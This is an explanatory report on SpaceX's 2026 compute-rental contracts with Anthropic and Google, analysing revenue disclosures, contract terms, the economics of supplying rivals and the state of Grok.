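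### What SpaceX has earned from "Customer B"

SpaceX publishes the share of its revenue that comes from its largest customers but doesn't name them. In the third quarter of 2026, a buyer of computing power that it calls "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its $14.575 billion in revenue. That is about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month.

Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. 杨 writes in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* that the report relied on one person familiar with the matter. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond.

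The claim that Customer B is Anthropic rests on one anonymous source, but the figures support it. The average of $1.68 billion a month is above the June rate and a little over half the October rate, as one would expect while SpaceX was still adding capacity. Google can't be Customer B, because it was paying a reduced fee until the end of September, and even three months at its full price would come to only $2.76 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reports that Anthropic's amended S-1 of 2 November recorded $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments in the third quarter, almost exactly what SpaceX earned from Customer B. Anthropic did not name the supplier, and Cape Fear Advisors does not claim that the two figures prove the link, but they very likely describe the same transactions.

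The $1.68 billion is the revenue SpaceX counted as earned in the quarter, which can differ from the cash it received. One customer, possibly the same one, accounted for 27.7% of the money customers owed SpaceX in the third-quarter report. So "Anthropic paid SpaceX about $1.7 billion a month last summer" is a fair approximation of the payments.

The percentages can also be used to estimate roughly the reduced fee for May and June, which SpaceX never disclosed. Customer B supplied 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 24.2% over the first nine months of the year. SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter was $4.694 billion. Assuming that Customer B bought nothing before April, those figures imply second-quarter revenue of roughly $7.8 billion, of which Customer B supplied about $1.5 billion. Two months at the full June price would have cost $2.5 billion, so if Customer B is Anthropic, it paid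 around 60% of the normal rate for those months. Because the published percentages are rounded, the estimate could be off by about $100 million either way.

Anthropic quickly became the largest customer of SpaceX, which had relied largely on rockets, satellites and government contracts for its income. SpaceX's total revenue rose 161% from a year earlier, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, and its AI unit made its first profit. The only other customer above a tenth of revenue supplied 16.6%, about half as much as Anthropic. 杨 suggests that this customer is several US government agencies counted together, and notes that it supplied about a fifth of revenue in 2025.

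### Why "up to $120.5 billion" is not a debt

The October total of $120.5 billion is a ceiling, which Anthropic would reach only if SpaceX delivered everything and both agreements ran to the end. Unlike a borrower repaying a debt of that size, Anthropic can stop the monthly fees by giving notice once the non-cancelable periods are over. SpaceX can also end the agreements, and Anthropic would then owe nothing for the remaining months. IBTimes UK also described the sum as a spending ceiling that the parties could reduce or cancel under certain conditions.

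From December onward, Anthropic is committed to paying somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the headline figure, on top of what it will already have paid for 2026. This estimate assumes that Anthropic starts paying the full $3.1 billion a month on 1 December and gives notice on both agreements as early as it can. If it can give notice on one agreement at the start of January and on the other at the start of March, it pays for both from December through March, which comes to $12.4 billion, and then for only one in April and May. Those two months could add as much as $6.2 billion, but Anthropic has not disclosed how the monthly payment is divided between the agreements. If notice is possible only at the end of January and March, each agreement ends a month later and the total could reach about $21.7 billion.

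The same reasoning applies to the older headline total of $45 billion. In July, Cape Fear Advisors estimated that either side could hold the other to only three months' fees, about $3.8 billion. That estimate left out the three-month opening period. Including it, the binding part of the June terms was at most $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the total, before subtracting the discount for May and June.

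Cape Fear Advisors noticed that, under the October figures, Anthropic's payments would fall short of the $120.5 billion ceiling if the agreements' end date were still May 2029, as it was in June. Anthropic would pay $93 billion at the full rate over the 30 months from December 2026. Payments for the earlier months would bring the total to between $101.75 billion at the June rate and $114.7 billion at the full rate, leaving between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of the ceiling unspent.

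If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX earned about $6.5 billion from it through September. Assuming payments for October and November were between the summer average and the full rate, the total by May 2029 would be $103 billion to $106 billion. That would leave $15 billion to $18 billion under the ceiling, enough for another five or six months. So either the companies extended the agreements into the autumn of 2029, or the ceiling includes room for spending that Anthropic does not currently expect. Anthropic states in its filing only that the terms extend "into 2029", which is consistent with both explanations.

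## The view that selling to a rival is ordinary business

When SpaceX and Anthropic announced their deal in May 2026, Musk explained the sale to a competitor by comparing it to SpaceX's launch business. He wrote that SpaceX launches "hundreds of satellites for competitors with fair terms and pricing" and would provide compute in the same way to AI companies that take "the right steps" to make their technology good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the post.

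There is a decent argument that selling to a rival is ordinary business. A data centre costs billions to build and earns nothing while it stands idle. An owner who refuses a good offer from a competitor loses the money, and the competitor may well find what it needs elsewhere. The owner doesn't have to like a customer to sell to it, so on this view neither the contract nor Musk's jokes about Anthropic need any special explanation.

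### Launches for Starlink's competitors

SpaceX sells internet access through its Starlink satellites and also launches satellites for companies that sell similar services. OneWeb turned to SpaceX in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended its launches on Russian rockets. The Space Review's *SpaceX launches a debate on monopolies* reported that, by September 2023, Rivada had bought a dozen launches and Telesat had bought 14, for a network that will compete with Starlink. When the last of OneWeb's first-generation satellites launched in October 2024, Musk wrote that OneWeb had paid the "same price as other customers", with "no favoritism to our own system", Teslarati reported.

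Launching for OneWeb was a fairly mild test of SpaceX's willingness to serve rivals, because OneWeb sells mainly to businesses. Amazon's satellite network, Leo (formerly Project Kuiper), competes with Starlink much more directly. Amazon at first booked up to 83 launches with three other rocket companies and none with SpaceX. A shareholder sued, suggesting that the rivalry between Musk and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was partly to blame and citing years of Musk's tweets taunting Bezos. The Space Review said an order from Amazon would test whether SpaceX was really open to any customer.

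Amazon has since placed several orders, and reports that it secured another 10 launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9 in late 2025. That made 13 in total, three of which had already flown, according to *Amazon is buying more 10 Falcon launches 9*. Musk's "hundreds" of satellites is also about right, since the OneWeb flights carried roughly 150 and the three Amazon flights carried 72.

SpaceX made some of these sales when refusing could have seriously hurt Starlink's competitors. In 2023 it was the only Western company with large commercial rockets available soon. Vikram Nidamaluri of the investment bank Lazard worried that SpaceX could hold those competitors back by telling them to wait until 2028. Tom Ochinero, then SpaceX's head of commercial sales, replied that Starlink missions "will move out of the way as needed" for other customers. The Space Review found little evidence that SpaceX had abused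 its position.

SpaceX may not always have offered rivals "fair terms". In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX had asked OneWeb for concessions over radio spectrum while the two were negotiating launches. Gizmodo's *SpaceX Reportedly Strong-Arms Spectrum From Rivals Who Want a Ride* notes that OneWeb confirmed a spectrum agreement but denied any link to the launches. Lennighan (2024), in *SpaceX accused of forcing spectrum-sharing deals*, treated the story as rumour, though she thought it might prompt calls to separate Starlink from the rocket business. If the report is right, Musk's "same price" could still be true in dollars, but OneWeb may also have had to make concessions over spectrum.

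SpaceX has also become less accommodating in writing. In its 2026 S-1, it warns that it may prioritise its own payloads over "additional" US government contracts and outside customers because it plans to put data centres in orbit, according to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*. "Additional" suggests that SpaceX would turn down new work rather than break signed contracts, but this still falls short of Ochinero's promise.

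Renting chips to Anthropic while mocking it on X is unremarkable by the standard of SpaceX's dealings with Amazon, a competitor that pays it to launch satellites. Amazon's licence required it to have 1,616 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026. It expected to have about 700, so it asked the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for relief. SpaceX opposed the request, proposing that Amazon keep launching but that the FCC move the missing satellites to a later licensing round. The FCC's *Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026) let Amazon keep its licence for them, though any launched late would temporarily lose spectrum priority.

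### AI companies that supply their competitors

Anthropic was buying from competitors long before it dealt with Musk. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude, rents cloud capacity to Anthropic and agreed in October 2025 to give it access to up to a million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Amazon sells its own Nova models and supplies Anthropic with data centres and chips. Both companies are among Anthropic's largest investors, so they recover some of what they lose when Claude takes customers from them. SpaceX has not disclosed a stake in Anthropic.

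Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, has released its own models since 2023. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. OpenAI also buys capacity from rivals. It agreed that month to buy $38 billion of capacity from Amazon over seven years, and it rents from Google.

By September 2026 Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over ten years, with six partners, according to a Reuters report relayed by 龙. The partners include Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all have models that compete with Claude. At most $84.5 billion of the spending, about a sixth, would go to SpaceX. SpaceX's share of the spending over the next three years is probably larger, because its contracts end in 2029.

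Meta, which also develops AI models, was reportedly in talks in July to lease computing capacity to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*. SpaceX also rents capacity to Reflection AI, a start-up, and held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

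Apple and Samsung kept doing business through an earlier dispute that was nearly as bitter. Samsung made the main processor for the first iPhone in 2007 and kept making Apple's processors after its own Galaxy phones became the iPhone's chief competitor. Apple sued Samsung for copying in 2011, and Samsung ran advertisements making fun of people who queued for iPhones. Samsung still supplied chips to Apple, and in 2017 it began supplying iPhone screens as well. But the quarrel gave Apple a good reason to find another supplier, and in 2014 it had started moving its processor orders to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

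### What Google pays SpaceX

Google supplies Anthropic and, like Anthropic, is a customer of SpaceX. Under a contract that SpaceX disclosed on 5 June 2026, Google rents about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with processors and memory, for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. That comes to about $30 billion if the contract runs its full length. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* sets out the terms. Google paid a reduced fee while SpaceX installed the chips. If SpaceX missed a 30 September deadline, Google could leave after a month's grace or take fewer chips for proportionally less money. After 31 December, either side can give 90 days' notice to end the contract. Dallas Express adds that Google keeps ownership of its models and data, as Anthropic does.

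Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents. Google ran short even though it probably owns more AI computing power than any other company and was planning to spend over $180 billion on infrastructure in 2026. That makes Anthropic's decision to rent from a competitor look less desperate. The comparison is slightly awkward, though, because Google has long owned a stake in SpaceX, which The Next Web expected to be worth more than $100 billion, so some of the rent Google pays comes back to it.

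The two contracts can also be used to check whether SpaceX charges competitors alike.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 terms | Google, June 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly price | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Price per GPU per month | About $3,850 | About $8,360 |
| Runs through | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Earliest possible exit | Early November 2026 | About 1 April 2027 |

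Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic. Much of the gap may be due to the age of the hardware, since two-thirds of Anthropic's chips were the older ones at Colossus 1. SpaceX did not specify which chips Google would get. If they are like those at Colossus II, Epoch AI's capacity counts imply that Google pays about $3,300 a month for the equivalent of one H100, still over 40% more than the roughly $2,300 Anthropic pays. Anthropic may have received a discount because it rented three times as many chips and signed first. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing power immediately.

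Musk's "same price" rule for rockets doesn't seem to hold for chips, but there is no sign that he overcharged Anthropic, which he had called evil. This comparison covers only the June terms. Anthropic's filings of October and November 2026 put the later price at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but reports of that price give no chip count. Google's current payments are also slightly uncertain. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that The New York Times put them at roughly $800 million a month in November. The filed price deserves more weight than that figure, unless SpaceX delivered fewer chips than it promised.

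### When selling to a rival pays

A company that owns chips and sells its own AI model gains by renting the chips to a competitor when:

**rent − running cost > profit from own use + (q × profit lost to a stronger rival)**

Profit from own use is what the chips would earn running the seller's own products, after running costs. The profit lost to a stronger rival is the business the seller's products lose because the rival has more capacity. q is the chance that the rival could not have bought that capacity elsewhere. If the rival could certainly have done so, q is zero and the seller can ignore this loss, because refusing the sale would not have prevented it.

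Suppose, with illustrative numbers that are not estimates for SpaceX, that a block of chips rents for $1 billion a month and costs $100 million to run, leaving the owner $900 million. If the owner used the chips itself, it would earn $300 million a month. A competitor with the extra capacity would take $1.2 billion a month of profit from the owner, and there is a 25% chance (q) that the competitor couldn't have found the chips elsewhere. Keeping the chips is then worth $300 million plus a quarter of $1.2 billion, or $600 million a month, so the owner is $300 million a month better off selling. If q were 60%, keeping the chips would be worth $1.02 billion a month, and the owner should keep them. The two options are worth the same when q is 50%.

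SpaceX's running costs are low. Electricity for Anthropic's 325,000 chips would cost about $40 million a month at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 3% of the June rent. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research told Roytburg (2026) that renting out Colossus 1 was "a very good business decision", because SpaceX had already paid for the building and had little left to pay except electricity and staff. He guessed that revenue would be $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Two weeks later, SpaceX filed a price that came to $15 billion a year, for a larger number of chips.

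SpaceX probably also gave up little profit by not using the chips itself, since Chkaiban put Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year. Nicolas Owens, a Morningstar analyst, agrees that SpaceX earns far more from renting out the chips than from Grok, according to 凤凰网.

The defence that Anthropic would have got the chips anyway is weak for the first few months. Anthropic has plenty of suppliers in the long run, but in May 2026 few could deliver within weeks. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google had not ended its shortage of computing power, and that it passed over specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave for a bigger block of capacity in one place. The shortage that let SpaceX charge so much also made its help more valuable to Anthropic.

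The deal can still make sense with a high q if SpaceX had little profit to lose. Customers whom Anthropic turned away for lack of capacity would probably have gone to OpenAI or Google before Grok. That gave Musk a reason to sell, since he was in court against OpenAI that week. "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner", the market researcher Ben Pouladian wrote in a post that Axios quoted.

How much SpaceX might lose later depends on how successful Grok could become. SpaceX told investors that AI made up 93% of its $28.5 trillion potential market. Anyone who believed that should have wanted a very high price for strengthening Anthropic. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* instead concluded from the deal that SpaceX's computing infrastructure is a valuable business whether or not its own models succeed.

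The condition also changes once SpaceX builds capacity in order to rent it. The construction cost of Colossus 1 was already spent, so it had no bearing on the decision. In November 2026 SpaceX announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. If it builds any of that capacity for competitors, their rent has to cover construction too, and customers who can leave on 90 days' notice may not stay long enough for that. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* called the Anthropic and Google contracts "commercially fragile" for this reason.

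### Refusing to supply

Economists call the opposite strategy foreclosure. A company that controls something its competitors need refuses to sell it to them, to win their customers for its own product. It need not refuse outright. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit by making its competitors' supplies more expensive, and slow delivery or worse service can have much the same effect. Nidamaluri's worry about launch dates in 2028 was about foreclosure.

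Economists expect a company to refuse to sell to a competitor when the competitor has no good alternative supplier, many of the customers it loses would switch to the company that refused, and those customers are worth more than the lost sale. In these cases, q and the lost profit are both large. The Chicago school of antitrust economists objected that refusal is not always the best choice even then, because a seller with that much power can often charge more instead. This is a good objection where the seller can set a high enough price.

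Withholding supply from a rival looks more likely to help Starlink than Grok. The FCC observed in June 2026 that SpaceX was the only company providing broadband to American consumers from low orbit, so a household that cannot get Amazon's service may well choose Starlink. SpaceX therefore had a stronger motive to refuse to launch Amazon's satellites than to refuse to supply Anthropic with chips, but it launched them anyway. This is the best evidence for Musk's comparison. It is not conclusive, because Amazon has more than 100 launches booked, most with other companies, which limits what SpaceX could achieve by refusing.

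Anthropic reportedly refused to supply a rival in January 2026, when it cut off xAI's access to Claude. This lost Anthropic very little revenue and made work harder for xAI's engineers, at least until they found another tool. Whatever its reasons, Anthropic was less willing to supply xAI then than SpaceX was to supply Anthropic in May.

### Where the comparison with rockets fails

The satellite companies that SpaceX helps are far behind it. Starlink had more than 9,600 satellites in orbit and about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026, according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), while Amazon had just over 200 satellites. SpaceX is also helping Anthropic, which Musk says is ahead in AI. A market leader risks little by helping a newcomer, so SpaceX's record in satellites doesn't show how it would treat a company that is beating it.

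Another difference is that SpaceX fits competitors' launches in around its own, but has given one competitor the use of much of its AI hardware. Of its 165 launches in 2025, 123 were for its own Starlink network and 42 were for everyone else, according to the newsletter longyield. Anthropic's June terms covered 325,000 GPUs, about half of all the chips that Epoch AI had counted at the two Colossus sites.

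Musk also attached a condition to compute that he doesn't attach to rocket launches, such as the one SpaceX sold to OneWeb. He offered compute to AI companies that are good for humanity and reserved the right to take it back from those that are not.

Few suppliers call a customer evil, and Samsung's advertisements were mild by comparison. Musk's taunts did not stop Amazon from buying launches, so customers evidently tolerate insults when they need the product. The insults matter more to whether customers trust SpaceX to treat them fairly. A cloud company with thousands of customers must protect its reputation for neutrality, because if it mistreated one customer over a grudge, the others would start looking for a new supplier. That risk protects each customer better than most contracts could. SpaceX has this kind of reputation in launches, where it has flown 19 missions with the satellite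 operator SES since 2013. It has rented out chips on a large scale only since May 2026, to a handful of companies.

Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that one huge site in Memphis doesn't reproduce what Amazon's cloud offers large customers, who care about location and backups if something fails. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management gave the Anthropic deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk, who he said "can change his mind." Sridhar Tayur, who teaches operations management at Carnegie Mellon, asked whether renting was "a one-off thing" or would become a permanent line of business. Cray was more confident and expected other buyers to want the capacity if the current ones left.

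Later events have mostly supported Cray's view. SpaceX and Anthropic enlarged their deal in October, and on 28 November Musk wrote that Google had "expressed interest in renting more compute from us" (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). Google has not confirmed this. If Musk is right, SpaceX will have more to lose by treating any one customer badly, and its compute business will look more like its rocket business than it did in May.

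## The view that SpaceX sells because its own AI fell behind

Musk's AI company built Colossus 1 to train Grok. Less than two years after the first chips there started running, SpaceX rented the whole site to a competitor. One explanation is that SpaceX had more chips than Grok needed, because too few people paid for Grok and SpaceX's engineers couldn't use the hardware efficiently enough. Eight days after the deal, *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), an article in the news outlet Puck, suggested that xAI might be "waving the white flag" in the race to build frontier models.

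Musk has since conceded part of this to his staff and sometimes in public, but he has not said that Grok is finished, and SpaceX is not spending as if it were.

### How little of Colossus 1 Grok needed

Grok had about 117 million monthly users at the end of March 2026, according to daily.dev's *xAI burned $6.4B last year*, which summarises SpaceX's S-1. SpaceX counted 550 million across X and Grok together, so Grok had about a fifth of the total. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research put Grok's revenue in May at under $1 billion a year, or less than $9 per user. Anthropic was then on track for more than $40 billion, Roytburg reported. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Axios that Colossus 1 "ended up with capacity that Grok's user base never grew into".

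Within two weeks, SpaceX's S-1 showed that Chkaiban had greatly underestimated Anthropic's rent, so his figure for Grok deserves some caution too. SpaceX's later results support the Grok figure, though. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported second-quarter AI revenue of $2.6 billion, of which $1.6 billion came from new computing contracts. The other $1 billion included advertising and subscriptions on X as well as Grok.

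Two weeks before the deal, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and that some xAI staff were using alternatives such as Claude to write code.

In May, The Information reported that Musk's company was using only 11% of the potential of its chips. Axios repeated the figure but added that it was unclear whether the cause was weak demand, poor utilisation or both. If the chips have no work to do, their owner gives up nothing by renting them out. But engineers also measure utilisation as the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. This share is low even at good labs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported about 40% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. A busy data centre with bad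 software could have 11% utilisation by this measure, and renting it out would mean stopping real work.

The New York Times later reported that less than half of the capacity at Colossus 1 was in use in 2025, according to 凤凰网. Both figures could be right. If, for example, 45% of the chips were working and each reached a quarter of its top speed, the overall figure would be about 11%. The two reports may cover different months and sites, but together they make it likely that many chips were idle.

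SpaceX also had technical trouble using the site. Bloomberg reported in June that its engineers faced delays connecting Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away, and that an ageing network and a mix of chip generations made things worse (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

These faults hurt training much more than inference. In a training run, thousands of chips work on one model and keep exchanging results, so the slowest chip or connection holds up the rest. In inference, a small group of chips can answer each request on its own. Colossus 1, which has three kinds of Nvidia chip, could therefore be poor for training Grok but still good for running Claude.

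Constantin attributes the rental to these problems rather than to surplus capacity. Both probably contributed, given how empty the site was in 2025. Either explanation makes SpaceX look worse at AI than at construction. But if the network was a major cause, the rental is weaker evidence about demand for Grok than Rolfes's comment suggests.

### The share offering

Idle chips would have been awkward to explain to investors. When a company no longer expects an asset to earn back its recorded value, it has to write the asset down and report a loss. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion, so the multibillion-dollar write-down that Axios thought Musk would avoid is plausible.

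Renting computing power to a well-known customer could also lead investors to see SpaceX more as a cloud company than a rocket company, and to pay more for each dollar of its profit. Roytburg reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon traded at roughly twice the multiple of expected profits that Boeing and Lockheed Martin did. The analysts she interviewed thought the coming prospectus was the reason for the deal.

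The dates fit this theory. In 2025 several executives urged Musk to rent out idle chips and he refused, according to 凤凰网's account of the Times report. He changed his mind in April 2026, the same month SpaceX confidentially filed for its share sale. But Anthropic also approached him that month, and a request from a customer that size might have been enough by itself to change his mind.

The software engineer Martin Alderson doubted that the share sale was the only motive. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) (a REIT is a company that owns property and collects rent), he argues that there was probably some financial engineering, and points out that Google, a large SpaceX shareholder, also gained from a high valuation. But he thinks the chip shortage and SpaceX's ability to build data centres faster than its competitors were just as real.

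Events after the share sale support him. SpaceX had its money by mid-June, and by October it had enlarged its contracts with Anthropic. The rentals were by then greatly improving its finances. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter and passed Starlink's. If the unnamed "Customer B" in SpaceX's filings is Anthropic, it supplied about two-thirds of that AI revenue. SpaceX went from an operating loss of $143 million in the second quarter to an operating profit of $2.8 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

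### What Musk told his engineers

On 23 November 2026, The New York Times reported that Musk had told employees SpaceX was behind Anthropic, OpenAI and other competitors in AI, and would make more money renting chips to them than keeping all the chips for its own products. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, as Faisal notes, and had seen internal messages. The messages show that in August Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". Much of the rest of the report relies on the three people, whom the newspaper did not name. SpaceX did not comment, according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

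Musk made some engineers explain every week why they needed their GPUs. He warned that he might fire anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. He also told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks", the standard tests labs use to compare their models. He said a company that couldn't pay for its chips would go bankrupt or become a "computer rental company".

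Several headlines took this to mean that Musk was choosing rental income over Grok. The longer quotation that Ehsan gives doesn't really support that reading. In it, Musk described renting out computing power, like bankruptcy, as something that happens to companies whose products don't earn enough, and then told his engineers to bring in more revenue. The name he gave the chat sounds like a taunt meant to push them to do that.

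Musk had been saying similar things for months. In July he publicly called Anthropic the leader in AI. In August he told the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The Times report is more important because it connects Grok's position to the rentals, a connection Musk had not made in public.

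SpaceX's AI business, since renamed SpaceXSI, has also been dropping projects. In September it closed one that offered animated AI companions. In the autumn it moved resources away from Digital Optimus, a joint effort with Tesla to train Grok to do office work. In November Mike Nicolls, who runs the AI business, announced that he was breaking up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. At a staff meeting that month, he said several times that SpaceX trailed Anthropic.

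The Tesla engineers from Digital Optimus went to work on Grok's core model and its programming ability. Musk probably wouldn't have assigned them there if he were giving up on Grok, so the cuts look more like an attempt to catch up in fewer areas at once.

### Income per chip

The contracts contain enough information to apply Musk's yardstick. An average month has 730 hours, so under the terms filed in June 2026 the hourly rent for one GPU is:

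- Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours = $5.27, or about $3,850 a month
- Google: $920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours = $11.46, or about $8,360 a month

Google seems to pay much more per chip than Anthropic, perhaps largely because its chips are newer. Alderson suspects that Google is getting GB200s while Anthropic has mostly older H100s and H200s, though he calls this speculation. He based his calculation on the 220,000 chips announced for Colossus 1, which would put Anthropic's rent at $7.78 per chip per hour, but the June price also covered chips at Colossus II. Outsiders can't update the calculation for the price of about $3.1 billion a month expected from December 2026 without knowing how many chips it covers.

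Grok's revenue is low by this measure. Even if the 325,000 chips in Anthropic's June contract had produced all of Grok's $1 billion a year, they would have earned about $256 per chip per month, a fifteenth of what Anthropic agreed to pay.

Rent at these prices also pays for the chips quickly. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus II imply a cost of at most $81,000 per chip, including the building and equipment around it. If the chips Google rents cost the same, its rent would cover them in under ten months, not counting running costs. This is consistent with what SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told investors in August, that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year.

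Revenue per GPU, however, is a harsh measure of a lab that is trying to catch up, because a chip training a model earns nothing until the model is ready and someone pays to use it. A company that strictly followed this measure would rent out all its chips today, leaving none to train a better model to sell next year.

Rents may also fall. On 28 November Musk wrote that prices were dropping for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs but still rising for large clusters suited to training, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic要跑？马斯克急寻大租客* (2026). The outlet doubts that current rents will last once SpaceX and the big technology companies open the data centres planned for 2027.

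### Grok's standing and Musk's forecasts

SpaceX can point to several signs that it is still trying to win. Musk said it had moved Grok's training to Colossus II before leasing out Colossus 1. The company presented the Anthropic contracts, in the S-1 passage that Willison reproduced, as an example of renting out "select compute capacity" while it trained Grok 5. It paid $60 billion for Cursor, largely to get better at programming, where Grok was weak. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told investors in August that use of Grok had tripled after the release of Grok 4.5 in July, though she gave no starting figure.

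Musk also argues that building data centres is one of SpaceX's strengths. In August he compared having rocket scientists do it to the Yankees playing a children's baseball team, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026). If he is right, SpaceX would have good reason to rent out chips, as Google does with its own, even if Grok were the best model in the world.

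Musk's forecasts for Grok have been too optimistic so far. In late June he said Grok 4.5 might pass Claude Opus, but on 9 July, the day after its public release, he ranked Anthropic's models first. In August he told investors that Grok 5 should be out before the end of the year, and that training it on all the data SpaceX had ever produced would make Grok "by far the best engineer".

IBTimes UK reported that by 10 November Musk was saying that Grok 4.8, still unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. That would be January or February 2027, at least seven months after SpaceX disclosed that Grok 5 was in training.

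Grok is currently outside the top three. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 is newer than Opus 5.5, so Grok could still be behind Anthropic even if Musk's latest forecast comes true.

### Whether the rent helps Grok

Renting out chips could help Grok by paying for more of them, or hurt it by giving Claude chips that Grok needs. In August, Musk said that training Grok might eventually take only about 10% of SpaceX's capacity. In October, he said that SpaceX would keep about half of its capacity and rent out the other half, with the split varying between 40:60 and 60:40. The table applies those shares to SpaceX's October growth forecast, as reported by 字母榜.

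| | Total capacity | Half, for SpaceX's own use | A tenth, for training Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026, before the rentals | 1.0 GW | All of it | Not disclosed |
| End of 2026, forecast | 2.5–3 GW | 1.25–1.5 GW | 0.25–0.3 GW |
| End of 2027, target | About 13 GW | About 6.5 GW | About 1.3 GW |

After renting out half, SpaceX would still have more capacity for itself at the end of 2026 than it had in total before Anthropic arrived. Capacity for training looks tighter, since a tenth of this year's total would be less than Colossus 1 alone. But Musk was describing a later stage, so the real share is probably higher for now. If SpaceX meets its target for 2027, even a tenth would exceed all the capacity it owned in March 2026. That target is demanding, since it means adding 10 gigawatts in a year.

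Anthropic's rent covers only part of that expansion. At the full price of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $37 billion a year. 金融界 reports that SpaceX expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital projects in the last quarter of 2026 alone. SpaceX has to cover much of the rest with shareholders' money and borrowing, including $44 billion it has arranged to finance Nvidia's next generation of chips.

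More chips also won't move Grok up the rankings if Claude improves just as quickly, and half of the computing capacity SpaceX builds is meant for tenants such as Anthropic. Ehsan warns that the tenants may use it to extend their lead. But Musk's company had more chips than it could use in 2025 and still fell behind. A chip shortage evidently didn't hold Grok back that year, so renting out the spare chips probably did Grok little harm.

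That would change if Grok 5 were good enough for customers to want more of it than SpaceX's half could supply. Musk expects it to overtake Opus 5.5 in January or February 2027, and the first of the Anthropic agreements can be ended on 90 days' notice after its non-cancelable period ends in January. If his forecast is right this time, he will have to decide whether the chips rented to Anthropic would be worth more running Grok.

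## Why Anthropic buys from Musk, and the objections to it

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand for Claude. In May 2026 Amodei said that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen eightyfold in the first quarter. Both are annual rates, so demand roughly tripled that quarter, when the plan was for it to multiply by about 1.8. If demand matched the plan at the start of January, it was about 70% above it by the end of March. Revenue growth is consistent with this, as run-rate revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early May.

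Anthropic coped by capping how much each subscriber could use Claude in any five-hour period and lowering the caps at busy times. Even so, Morningstar reported that Anthropic's core services were working only about 99.1% of the time, which comes to almost 80 hours of downtime a year, compared with the industry's ideal of about five minutes.

On 6 May Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits in Claude Code for its Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. It also stopped lowering limits at busy times for Pro and Max subscribers, and let developers send far more requests to its Opus models. These changes took effect that day, although the SpaceX chips were only due within the month. Anthropic partly credited its other recent computing deals for the changes.

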